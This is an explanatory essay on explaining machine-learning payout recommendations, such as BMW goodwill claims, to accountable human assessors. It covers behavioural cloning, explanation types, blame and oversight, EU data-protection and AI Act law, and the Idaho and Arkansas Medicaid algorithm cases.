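# Explaining a learned system's payout recommendations to the people who must answer for them

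## What happens when a learned system recommends a payout?

Many organisations employ people to judge payout requests that fixed rules cannot fully settle. An organisation that has recorded those judgements can use them to train a machine learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to recommend a payout for a new one. The possible payouts often form an ordinal scale, a set of outcomes with a fixed order, such as shares of a bill from 0% to 100%. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make the outputs of such models understandable to the people who use them or answer for them.

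The carmaker BMW is an unusually well documented case. *Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Analytics for Automating Expert Ratings* (Haas, 2025), a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, describes how the company handles goodwill requests and how a model might help. Haas wrote the thesis as a BMW employee, and the company withheld the period of the data and the names of the national markets.

### From the dealer's request to the payout

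A goodwill request is a request for a manufacturer to pay for part or all of a repair after the legal warranty has ended, when it owes nothing. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) explains that under warranty, the law requires the manufacturer to fix a defect at its own expense, and a customer whose car it cannot repair may be able to withdraw from the purchase. The details vary by country, but these duties are definite enough for fixed rules to process most claims. For goodwill requests, the manufacturer sets its own policy, and it pays because it hopes the customers it helps will stay with the brand.

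The customer brings the car to a dealer, and the dealer asks the manufacturer for a contribution on the customer's behalf. The file holds the car's mileage and age, a code for the defect, the costs of parts and labour, and the share of each that the dealer wants the manufacturer to pay. It also shows whether the owner had the car serviced regularly, whether an outside guarantee exists, and what the dealer will contribute. The vehicle identification number gives further details, including the model and engine series.

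In countries where the law permits it, a set of fixed rules then checks the request. If the rules grant the request, the dealer gets the money and the process ends. Otherwise, the request goes to an assessor, who decides on the payout and answers for the decision, so only a person can finally refuse a request. At this stage the dealer can add a written comment or an attachment, such as a video of a rattling engine.

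In Haas's example, a dealer has labour costs of €1,149.82 and parts costs of €903.30, and asks the manufacturer to cover both in full. The assessor might look first at mileage and age, then at the defect, then at the service history. The assessor sets separate percentages for parts and labour, in steps of 10%. If the assessor grants 50% for labour and 100% for parts, the dealer receives €574.91 and €903.30, about 72% of the bill. Raising or lowering the labour percentage by one step would change the payment by about €115.

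How the assessor gets from the file to 50% is harder to say. Many national markets have a decision matrix, but Haas and his supervisor Eyke Hüllermeier, in a 2022 paper that the thesis reprints, call the result "often a commercial gut decision". The assessor has to weigh the customer's satisfaction against the cost to the company, usually without hearing what the customer did next. In the records, assessors grant 0% and 100% far more often than anything in between. Among partial payouts, 50% stands out. Assessors also choose 30% and 70% more often than neighbouring values, and rarely choose 10% or 90%.

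The company is interested in a model because of the volume of work. Of the 688,879 requests that Haas and Hüllermeier studied, the existing rules settled 349,488, or 50.73%, and people assessed the remaining 339,391. Much of that manual work came from one large market, which supplied 437,656 of the requests. The rules settled only 45.89% of requests there, compared with about 59% in the other four markets combined. The requests that reach people are also a selected group, since each has already failed to satisfy a rule.

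Ordered payouts also exist in the public sector, and a Dutch scheme shows how differently an organisation can define the steps. Schadefonds Geweldsmisdrijven, the state fund for victims of violent crime, pays victims one of six fixed amounts: €1,000, €2,500, €5,000, €10,000, €20,000 or €35,000. There is also a category 0, which brings no payment. The fund's *List of Injuries* (2024) gives general criteria for each category and then lists injuries by body part. A broken nose belongs in category 1, or in category 2 if it needed surgery. The loss of one eye belongs in category 4 and complete blindness in category 6. If a victim has several injuries, the most serious one determines the category, although three different physical injuries in the same category raise the category by one. The fund's medical adviser can examine injuries that the list omits.

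The fund adopted these amounts in October 2014. In *Schadefonds Geweldsmisdrijven*, Hepping and Hermsen (2025), who work for the fund, trace the change partly to a survey of victims. The victims' satisfaction had depended largely on how, and how quickly, their applications were handled, and also on whether the sum matched their expectations, so the fund wanted a quicker process with more predictable results. In 2020 the fund received 9,565 applications and paid just under €4,000 on average. *Schadefonds Geweldsmisdrijven* describes the top amount as rare.

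The fund differs from goodwill in two ways that matter here. First, its steps are unequal in money. A one-category mistake costs €1,500 at the bottom of the scale and €15,000 at the top, whereas a goodwill step is always a tenth of the cost in question. Second, the fund publishes its criteria before anyone applies, so a victim who receives €2,500 can usually find the line in the list that accounts for it, while a customer who receives 50% of a labour bill has no such list to consult.

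### Advising the assessor or replacing the assessor

Decision support is one of two ways BMW could use a model on the requests that its rules leave undecided. The system recommends a payout, and an assessor either accepts the figure or overrides it by making a different final decision. Haas and Hüllermeier thought this a sensible place to begin, because an expert keeps the last word and the recommendations might still make payouts more consistent across assessors. It saves less labour, since somebody still has to open every file. How well it protects against bad payouts also depends on how well the assessor can tell a poor recommendation from a good one. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

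Under automated decision-making, the model's output is the decision. The 2022 paper treats this as the eventual aim because only this arrangement directly removes the cost of manual assessment. It is also riskier, because no one checks the payout. If it is too low, the company may lose a customer, and if it is too high, the company loses money. A model also gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, which makes decisions consistent but repeats any mistake on every similar request. At present, a request that the rules do not grant goes to a person, whereas a model that decided alone could refuse a customer without anyone having read the file.

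Haas and colleagues confined their work to decision support because they regarded some wrong decisions as unavoidable. They propose that the assessor and the model each produce a figure independently. If the two figures differ, the assessor can call up an explanation and consider whether to revise the decision. This is a stricter form of decision support than showing the assessor the recommendation first, since the assessor already has a judgement to compare it with.

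The thesis adds a gradual route from one arrangement to the other. The model would first run in shadow mode, producing figures in the background so that experts could compare them with human decisions. It would then support decisions and finally automate them, with the option of going back a stage if circumstances changed. Even at the last stage, it would pass uncertain requests to a person. The 2022 paper left open how to separate simple requests from complex ones. Haas's later answer is a threshold on the model's uncertainty, but people have to choose the threshold, and a stricter one leaves them more files to assess.

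### Learning from decisions that have no answer key

BMW's model learns by behavioural cloning, which means training a model to reproduce the decisions that experts made in the past. The method comes from fields such as robotics and autonomous driving, where a machine learns from human demonstrations. For goodwill the demonstrations are old files. Write *x*ᵢ for the contents of file number *i*, and *a*ᵢ for the payout that the assessor granted. Training searches through a family of candidate functions π for the one that makes this average as small as possible:

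(1/*N*) · Σ ℓ(π(*x*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of files, and ℓ is a penalty for departing from the assessor's payout. The formula uses the file and the assessor's decision, but not what happened afterwards, so if the assessor was too generous, the model incurs a penalty for recommending less.

Learning from results would be better. With records of whether each customer later bought another car, statisticians could try to estimate how a payout affects loyalty, and the company could set its payouts accordingly. Haas gives several reasons why BMW cannot do this. The relevant outcomes may take years to appear, there are several of them, and the company never observes some of them. An experiment that assigned payouts at random would deny some customers help to gather data, which he considers ethically questionable.

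Even perfect records would show only what happened after the payout the assessor chose. Suppose an assessor grants 50% and the customer goes to another brand. Perhaps 80% would have kept the customer, or perhaps the customer was leaving anyway and 0% would have been the better commercial decision. A well-run experiment could show the average effect of different payouts across many similar requests, but no amount of data can show what a different payout would have done on this one.

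A deeper difficulty is that nobody has defined the correct payout. Hüllermeier introduced the term prescriptive machine learning for tasks in which a model recommends an action instead of predicting a fact. *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* (2021) gives the examples of a therapy plan for a patient and a diet for an athlete before a competition. Such plans can be better or worse, but there is no correct plan to compare them with, which machine learning researchers would call the ground truth. A goodwill payout has no ground truth either, because it is a compromise between satisfaction and cost that the company can change next year.

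Haas and Hüllermeier tested the model by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data, training on the rest, and comparing the model's output with what the assessors had granted. In sorting requests into no payout, partial payout and full payout, the model agreed with the assessors about 89% of the time, averaged over five markets, for both labour and parts. For partial payouts, its percentage differed from the assessor's by an average of about 4 percentage points for labour and 5 for parts. These are good results for a model that sees only the structured fields of the file and none of the comments or videos. But because they measure agreement with past assessors, an accuracy of 89% does not mean that 89% of the recommendations were right.

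The distinction matters because Haas thinks past decisions are flawed, and a model that copied them perfectly would repeat their flaws. Assessors fall back on 50%, and their generosity can shift with the available budget and the state of sales. In extreme cases, one assessor may choose 0% and another 100% from the same inputs, and no model could agree with both.

Haas uses expert agreement in place of the missing outcomes. The model's confidence may reflect broad agreement among experts on similar requests, which he treats as some evidence of a sound decision if the experts judged independently. BMW's assessors may not fully meet that condition, since those in a given market work under the same guidelines and supervisors. Their agreement may show little more than that they followed the guidelines.

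The company can also decide that it does not want a faithful copy of its assessors' decisions. Haas and Hüllermeier trained two versions of the model with different penalty tables: a customer-friendly version that penalized low payouts more heavily, and a cost-conscious version that penalized high payouts more heavily. In one market's test data, assessors had refused any contribution to parts on 586 requests. The customer-friendly version recommended full payment on 45 of these and the cost-conscious version on 20. The data cannot settle which version is better, so a person has to decide as a matter of policy.

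When an assessor grants 50% and the system recommends 80%, neither figure is automatically wrong. The assessor can only examine why the system recommended 80%, and needs an explanation to do so.

### The basic vocabulary of explanation

A readable model is one whose own form shows how each input affects the output. The simplest example is a points table, which subtracts points for mileage, adds points for a full service history, and uses the total to set the payout. Short lists of rules and small decision trees are readable in the same way. A black-box model doesn't show how its inputs affect the output. BMW's model is a black box because it combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and arranges them in two layers. Each calculation can be inspected, but there are too many for a person to follow, and the output comes with no explanation. Readability is a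 matter of degree, though, and a rule system that has grown for years can become almost as hard to follow.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training for a model that cannot be read directly. Some methods use the internal structure of one type of model. Others change the inputs and record how the output responds, so they work with any model. The result may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output for one case, a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the case that would have changed the recommendation, a simple rule, or a typical past case. Haas and colleagues chose the post-hoc route because BMW already had a model that performed well, and because the law does not require full transparency about goodwill. A post-hoc explanation is calculated separately from the recommendation, so it may not match what the model actually computes. Researchers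 call the degree of this match faithfulness.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, for instance by ranking the inputs by their average influence over thousands of requests. It suits the specialists who set BMW's goodwill policy, who can compare the ranking with what they believe should matter. They would want to know if the amount claimed was driving the payouts. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as the 50% recommended for this customer's labour bill. A global explanation cannot replace a local one, because an input that matters greatly on average may have had almost no influence on a particular request. An assessor whose own figure for a request differs from the recommendation needs a local explanation.

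## Why would an accountable assessor need reasons as well as a figure?

An assessor who has settled on 50% of a labour bill and sees a recommendation of 80% cannot choose between them from the numbers alone. A reason could help, but different tasks call for different reasons. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects to distinguish five uses of explanation: finding faults in a model, persuading officials to adopt it, deciding whether to act on a recommendation, choosing what action to take, and helping the affected person to appeal or to do better next time. The paper complains that researchers usually develop explanation methods with a vague goal such as transparency and no particular user in mind. The uses in goodwill cases are slightly different, but each still determines what the explanation would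 have to contain.

### What each use requires

The most immediate use of reasons is to help the assessor notice that the model missed something. BMW's model, for example, cannot read dealers' comments. If a dealer writes that the customer first reported the fault while the car was under warranty, the assessor may have good reason to pay more than the model recommends. Philosophers call such a fact a defeater, because it removes the grounds for relying on advice that is normally good. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for human control partly on the grounds that people can spot defeaters. To help them do so, an explanation has to show which facts the model used and which it never received. An assessor who sees only a list of the most influential inputs, such as "mileage, age, service history", cannot tell whether the model gave the dealer's comment little weight or never received it.

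The model can also be unreliable on an unusual request, even when it has all the relevant facts. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that feature attributions alone will expose this. They suggest that the user may also need to know how the case compares with the training data and how the model behaves on similar cases. For a fifteen-year-old car with very low mileage, a note that the training data included only a handful of such cars might help the assessor more than exact figures for how much age and mileage each contributed to the recommendation.

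Assessors also have to answer other people, such as a customer who receives 50% and will want to know why it was not more. American credit law sets an unusually detailed standard for such answers, although it does not apply to goodwill payouts. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. By this standard, "the car has covered 160,000 km and missed two services" would be an adequate reason for a goodwill payout, but "we consider many factors" would not.

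The standard also determines whose reasons the customer should hear. If the assessor kept 50%, the honest answer gives the assessor's reasons, not the model's reasons for 80%. A superior or an auditor needs both sets of reasons, because they will ask whether the payout followed the guidelines and why the assessor departed from the recommendation. The company has to store the explanation when the assessor decides, since developers may have retrained the model by the time the auditor asks.

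To treat like cases alike, an assessor has to compare them. If two customers with similar cars and similar faults receive 50% and 80%, the difference can damage the manufacturer's reputation, as Haas and colleagues point out. This can happen even with a consistent model, because people can override its recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same computed risk score. A useful explanation would name the fact that separates the two files, and the company would have to be willing to defend that fact as a reason for paying one customer more. Explaining each recommendation separately may not identify that fact, since both explanations could list mileage as the main factor.

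To discover that the model has copied a bad habit, someone who knows what ought to matter needs a global explanation of the model. Explanations don't reveal some habits. Counting payouts is enough to show that assessors favour 50%, and if the budget is not among the model's inputs, no explanation of the model will show that a tight budget caused a low figure.

In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) describe their model of credit card default, which relied too heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. It often failed to predict default by people who had just paid on time, and on-time payment by people who had recently paid late. The explanation revealed this reliance, but only comparing the predictions with what customers later did showed that the reliance was a mistake. No such comparison is possible for goodwill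 payouts, so if an explanation revealed that the model recommends more when the dealer asks for more, a person would have to judge whether that is wrong.

Explanations most need to be faithful when developers use them to correct the system, because an unfaithful one will lead developers to look for the error in the wrong place. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe systems that flag police officers at risk of misconduct. Investigators may take a long time to rule that an incident was unjustified, so a model trained on complete records can use rulings that would not yet exist when the police needed a prediction. An explanation that ranks the state of the case among the most important inputs would alert developers to the error.

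Developers need the assessor's reasons as well. Suppose an assessor raises a recommended payout from 80% to 100% because of a video of the engine. If the company later trains the model on that file, the training data will include the ordinary fields and the 100% but not the video, and the model will tend to recommend higher payouts on files with similar fields. A recorded reason would let developers exclude the file or add the missing fact as an input.

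### Who needs which explanation

Haas and colleagues divided the people with a stake in BMW's system into three groups. Assessors use the recommendations, IT specialists build and run the model, and "model breakers" check that the model serves the company's goals. The model breakers are the policy specialists at headquarters and in the national sales companies, the internal auditors, and the quality managers. Haas and colleagues did not list customers or dealers, although their general scheme includes people who only receive a decision, such as loan applicants.

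| Audience | Their question | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Should I change my figure for this request? | The facts the model used, the facts it lacked, and its behaviour on similar requests |
| Policy specialists, auditors and managers | Do payouts follow our policy? | Patterns across many requests, and stored reasons for past decisions |
| Technical staff | Where did this error come from? | A faithful account in terms of the model's actual inputs |
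| Customers and dealers | Why this payout, and is there a mistake in it? | A few principal facts in plain words, including those they can check |

One text cannot serve everyone in the table. In the police example, a senior officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", which refers to a statistical blend of several arrest figures. For a developer, the second phrase may be the accurate description. A loan applicant who is given a reason can reduce a debt and apply again, but a customer with a broken car can't change the car's age. A reason is mainly useful to the customer because it lets them point out an error, such as a service missing from the record. At BMW the reason would usually pass through the assessor and the dealer, which favours words over charts, since an assessor can repeat a sentence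 almost unchanged.

The model breakers need explanations they can use without relying on the developers. O'Shaughnessy observes that if only developers see the explanations, the same people produce the information, judge it and decide what to do about it. Guidance for American banks instead calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent people with the technical skill to find faults and the influence to get them fixed.

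### If the model performs well, why ask for reasons?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, proven performance matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium although it is still uncertain how it stabilises mood, because there was evidence that both drugs worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and they changed course only after clinical trials showed this was false. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will have a diagnosis missed as a result. According to Hall and colleagues, banks likewise trusted opaque neural networks to detect fraud for years before reliable explanation methods existed,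 because the networks performed well.

This is a good argument when someone can measure the outcome. A trial records whether the cancer came back, and a bank often finds out whether a payment was fraudulent. BMW can show only that its model agrees with past assessors, which is weaker evidence.

London's own standard leads to the same conclusion. He would restrict each model to the exact task on which tests have validated it. He applies this to a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, so using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. London concludes that the model must match the question, and he does not think the case shows a need for readable models. BMW's tests have validated its model for predicting what an assessor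 would grant, but not for deciding what the company should grant. A person has to make that decision, and needs to know what the recommendation is based on.

A model's average accuracy, even when good, also doesn't show the assessor which recommendations are wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues imagine a city in which 5% of homes contain lead hazards and a model that is right about 30% of the homes it selects. Inspectors using the model would find hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but about seven in ten of the selected homes would have none. An inspector should use the list, but the 30% figure doesn't help in deciding which addresses to skip.

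A clear explanation of why the model recommends 80% is not evidence that 80% is good for the company. Reliable data on whether customers stayed would be more useful than any explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The case for explanation is stronger for goodwill decisions than in much of medicine, because the assessor rarely learns how a decision turned out and so has little chance to learn from experience when the model is wrong.

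### Are human reasons any better?

People often construct their reasons after they have decided. An assessor who grants 50% out of habit can cite the mileage, even though the same mileage could have justified 40% or 60%. If the company accepts such reasons from its staff, it may seem unfair to require better ones from a model.

How much it matters whether a stated reason actually produced the figure depends on what the reason is for. A reason offered to a customer or an auditor is a justification. Others can check whether the mileage is correct, whether the policy treats it as relevant, and whether the assessor treats the next high-mileage car the same way, even if the assessor thought of the reason after choosing the figure. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related point that approximate explanations can help doctors justify decisions they made with a model's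 advice. But developers who want to correct a model need to know what actually produced the 80%. They can change the mileage, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes, whereas an assessor can only guess what he would have granted at a lower mileage.

Problems arise when an assessor presents the system's reason as their own. If an assessor copies "high mileage" from the screen into a letter, the customer may receive a reason that played no part in the assessor's thinking. If the system's explanation is unfaithful, that reason may also have had little effect on the model's calculation. The company can reduce this risk by asking assessors to write down their own reason before they see the system's.

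### Blame without control

A more serious objection is that the assessor may be blamed for the system's failures. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for failures they had little control over and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They shut off pumps the plant needed, and the press largely blamed human error.

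Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she does not claim that operators are always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. The technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain.

Green finds the same pattern in public policy. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies let agencies and vendors take credit for a system's successes and blame frontline staff for its failures. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators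 could have been more thorough, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

A goodwill assessor could end up in a similar position. If the assessor follows a recommendation of 80% that proves too generous, the company can say a person should have caught it. If the assessor overrides it and the customer leaves, the company can say the assessor ignored the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats approvals by a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours, as evidence that the oversight has failed. Adding an explanation to the screen could make matters worse, because the company could then say the assessor had seen the reasons.

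To answer this objection, an explanation would have to give the assessor more control. It would have to reveal errors before the company pays, as a direct gauge might have done at Three Mile Island, and the assessor would need time to read it and permission to act on it. It would also have to help an investigator trace a bad recommendation to the people who caused it. Most explanations don't cover how the model was built or chosen. For example, a list of inputs such as mileage and age would not show that managers had chosen the customer-friendly version of BMW's model. The record should therefore name the version and the person who approved it.

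Such records can become an empty routine, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls "oversight theatre". Green argues that the institution should bear the burden of proof and that, before using an algorithm, an agency should justify the decision in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan. A carmaker could gather such evidence by planting known errors among the recommendations in a trial. If its assessors missed most of them even with explanations on the screen, the company could hardly blame an assessor for missing a real one.

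## What does the law ask of the person and the organisation behind the decision?

A customer who asks a manufacturer for a goodwill payment has no right to the money, so few laws govern how the manufacturer decides. Someone who qualifies for publicly funded care has a right to it, and American courts have made governments explain why they reduced it. Insurance falls in between. An insurer owes what the policy promises, but how fully it must explain the amount it pays depends on the kind of insurance and where the customer lives.

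Goodwill payouts are still subject to some law. Each file concerns an identifiable customer, so in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. The GDPR covers any automated use of personal data, whether by a large model or a spreadsheet.

### When does a recommendation become a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the outcome and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h), which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes, also gives the claimant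 a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but neither article entitles the assessor to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an organisation to avoid both articles by placing a person between the model and the payout in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

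The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to close a gap that the law firm TLT describes, in which the bank lacked the information about how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which had it, would otherwise not have had to explain the score to the applicant.

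Unlike SCHUFA, BMW would own both the model and the decision, so no such gap arises. The reasoning about reliance could still matter. If assessors adopted the recommended step on nearly every request, a customer could argue that the model made the decisions and the assessors only confirmed them. BMW could answer this better if assessors chose their own figure first, as Haas and colleagues propose, and its record of overrides would be the obvious evidence.

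The customer would also have to show that the payout had a significant effect, which is doubtful when they receive half of a sum that nobody owed them. A small amount does not necessarily defeat a claim, however. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to the CJEU's press release. But that customer lost access to an ordinary service, and neither ruling concerned a voluntary payment.

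In the Austrian case, the operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which did not tell the customer enough about the logic of the assessment. The Court ruled in February 2025 that when Article 15(1)(h) applies, the organisation's explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the required content as the procedure and principles behind the result, rather than the algorithm. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not use it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

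That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. For a goodwill request, it might read, "With a complete service history, the recommendation would have been 70% instead of 50%." The Court also required the company to explain the principles it *actually* applied, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not be enough. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs, in private, the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

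### The AI Act separates the overseer from the claimant

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act covers the assessor. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, correctly interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

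None of this guarantees the assessor a reason for each recommendation. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account, so a supplier might try to comply by providing accuracy figures, training and a warning about unusual cases.

Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly harms, here the claimant, ask the deciding organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human makes the final decision, provided the decision rests on the system's output. It therefore fits decision support much better. An organisation would have to be able to say what the model recommended and what the assessor did with that recommendation.

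Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the relevant list is narrow. It includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public assistance, systems that assess creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The list does not include goodwill payments or car insurance, and its entry for health insurance refers to risk and pricing, not the payment of claims. Lawyers could disagree about whether it covers the Dutch fund for victims of violent crime, since the fund pays out public money but its payments may not count as essential assistance.

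The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties but depends on the same list.

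### Idaho's readable formula that officials could not explain

The most detailed court record of an unexplained payout comes from Idaho, where the formula was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, the state gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for support at home. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state set that budget. An interviewer, whom Idaho called an assessor, visited the person, ticked boxes on a form of about six pages, and copied the answers into a program. The assessor only described the person's needs. The program calculated the budget by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. For one claimant, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age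 and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

The formula was a readable points table, yet when budgets fell sharply, nobody could tell the claimants why. Their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told the US Senate about one client, Matthew S., whose budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000 (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). When Eppink wrote to ask how the state had calculated the new budgets, its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". Thirteen people sued, and under a court order, the state produced an Excel file with the formulas in hidden cells. Officials then testified that the budgets had fallen because the department had re-run its statistics, but none could explain why the new formulas cut some people's budgets so severely, and each referred the lawyers to a colleague.

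Eppink represents one side, but the court's findings make the confusion easier to understand. The department had derived the amounts from records of past spending, but could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, about a fifth. One of the rejected records gave a budget of $24 million. The department knew that it should recalculate the formula every year, but had not done so. It estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of people too little. Anyone with the spreadsheet could see that K.C.'s age had cost her $3,190.68, but explaining why it should cost that much required knowledge of the data and the statistics.

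The state had also abolished a human review of the calculated budgets, in which reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure is not the formula's error rate, since people with low budgets probably asked for a review more often. The remaining appeal was hard to win, because a manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no regulation defined, and did not have to give reasons for refusing.

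Because the claimants were entitled to the benefits, the state could not reduce them without due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The US District Court for the District of Idaho took this to include an explanation that a claimant could dispute, and it rejected three versions of the state's notice. The original notice included copies of the completed forms but no reason for the lower budget. The claimant needed to know what had changed since the previous year, which a complete list of the current year's inputs did not show.

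The third version came closer, but it had a single box for the interviewer to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. If a relative had told her that the claimant was now better at dressing, she could tick the box without mentioning the relative, and the claimant would not know what to dispute. The court suggested separating the two words and requiring an explanation whenever the interviewer relied on something she had not seen herself. The state owes this duty to the claimant, but cannot meet it unless its staff know and record the reasons.

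Claimants also needed to check the inputs. Interviewers copied scores by hand from a booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state kept the booklet out of appeal hearings because its publisher was worried about copyright. The court found that this violated due process, because claimants could not prove an error in a booklet they were not allowed to use. It also ordered the state to plan regular tests of the formula, define "health and safety", and make sure every claimant had someone competent to help with an appeal.

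According to Eppink, the claimants spent more than $40,000 on experts to win these protections, and their lawyers and paralegals worked more than 2,000 hours. The parties settled in 2016, but *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the claimants, reports that Idaho still has no fair replacement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

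### Arkansas won back its algorithm by announcing it properly

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, according to a timeline by the Arkansas Department of Human Services. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting eight hours of help a day. An interviewer typed in her answers and told her she would get about four. When Dobbs protested, the interviewer replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me", according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

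Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling that year in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017) accused the department's leaders of adopting a system they did not understand well enough to explain.

Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the company implementing the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Lawyers discovered this only through litigation. A list of the facts behind each result might have exposed the error sooner, because an interviewer could have noticed that a person's cerebral palsy was missing from it.

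The courts did not rule that Arkansas owed each person such a list. In May 2018 a circuit court barred the state from using the algorithm because the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The state could fix this by announcing the rule again. Legislators approved the rule later that year, although the chairman of the reviewing committee said it was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

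The state also could not simply return to the nurses. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Legal Aid of Arkansas wanted a person to be able to correct the algorithm, but the agency regarded that person's discretion as a source of arbitrary results. The conflict continues in Nebraska, where Legal Aid of Nebraska (2026) announced a lawsuit in May 2026 over a related assessment tool. The organisation is asking the court to require an objective process that also satisfies due process.

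### Who may refuse an insurance claim?

Some American states specify who must make the decision when a health insurer refuses to cover care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an insurer's AI system from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision, and the insurer must clearly explain any refusal to the patient. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such a refusal personally. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

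These laws protect the patient's access to a human decision and, in California, to a reason for it. They do not require the software to give the clinician an explanation. They also apply only to decisions about medical necessity, so they would not help a driver who thinks an insurer has offered too little for a damaged car.

### Australia's dispute over the power to override

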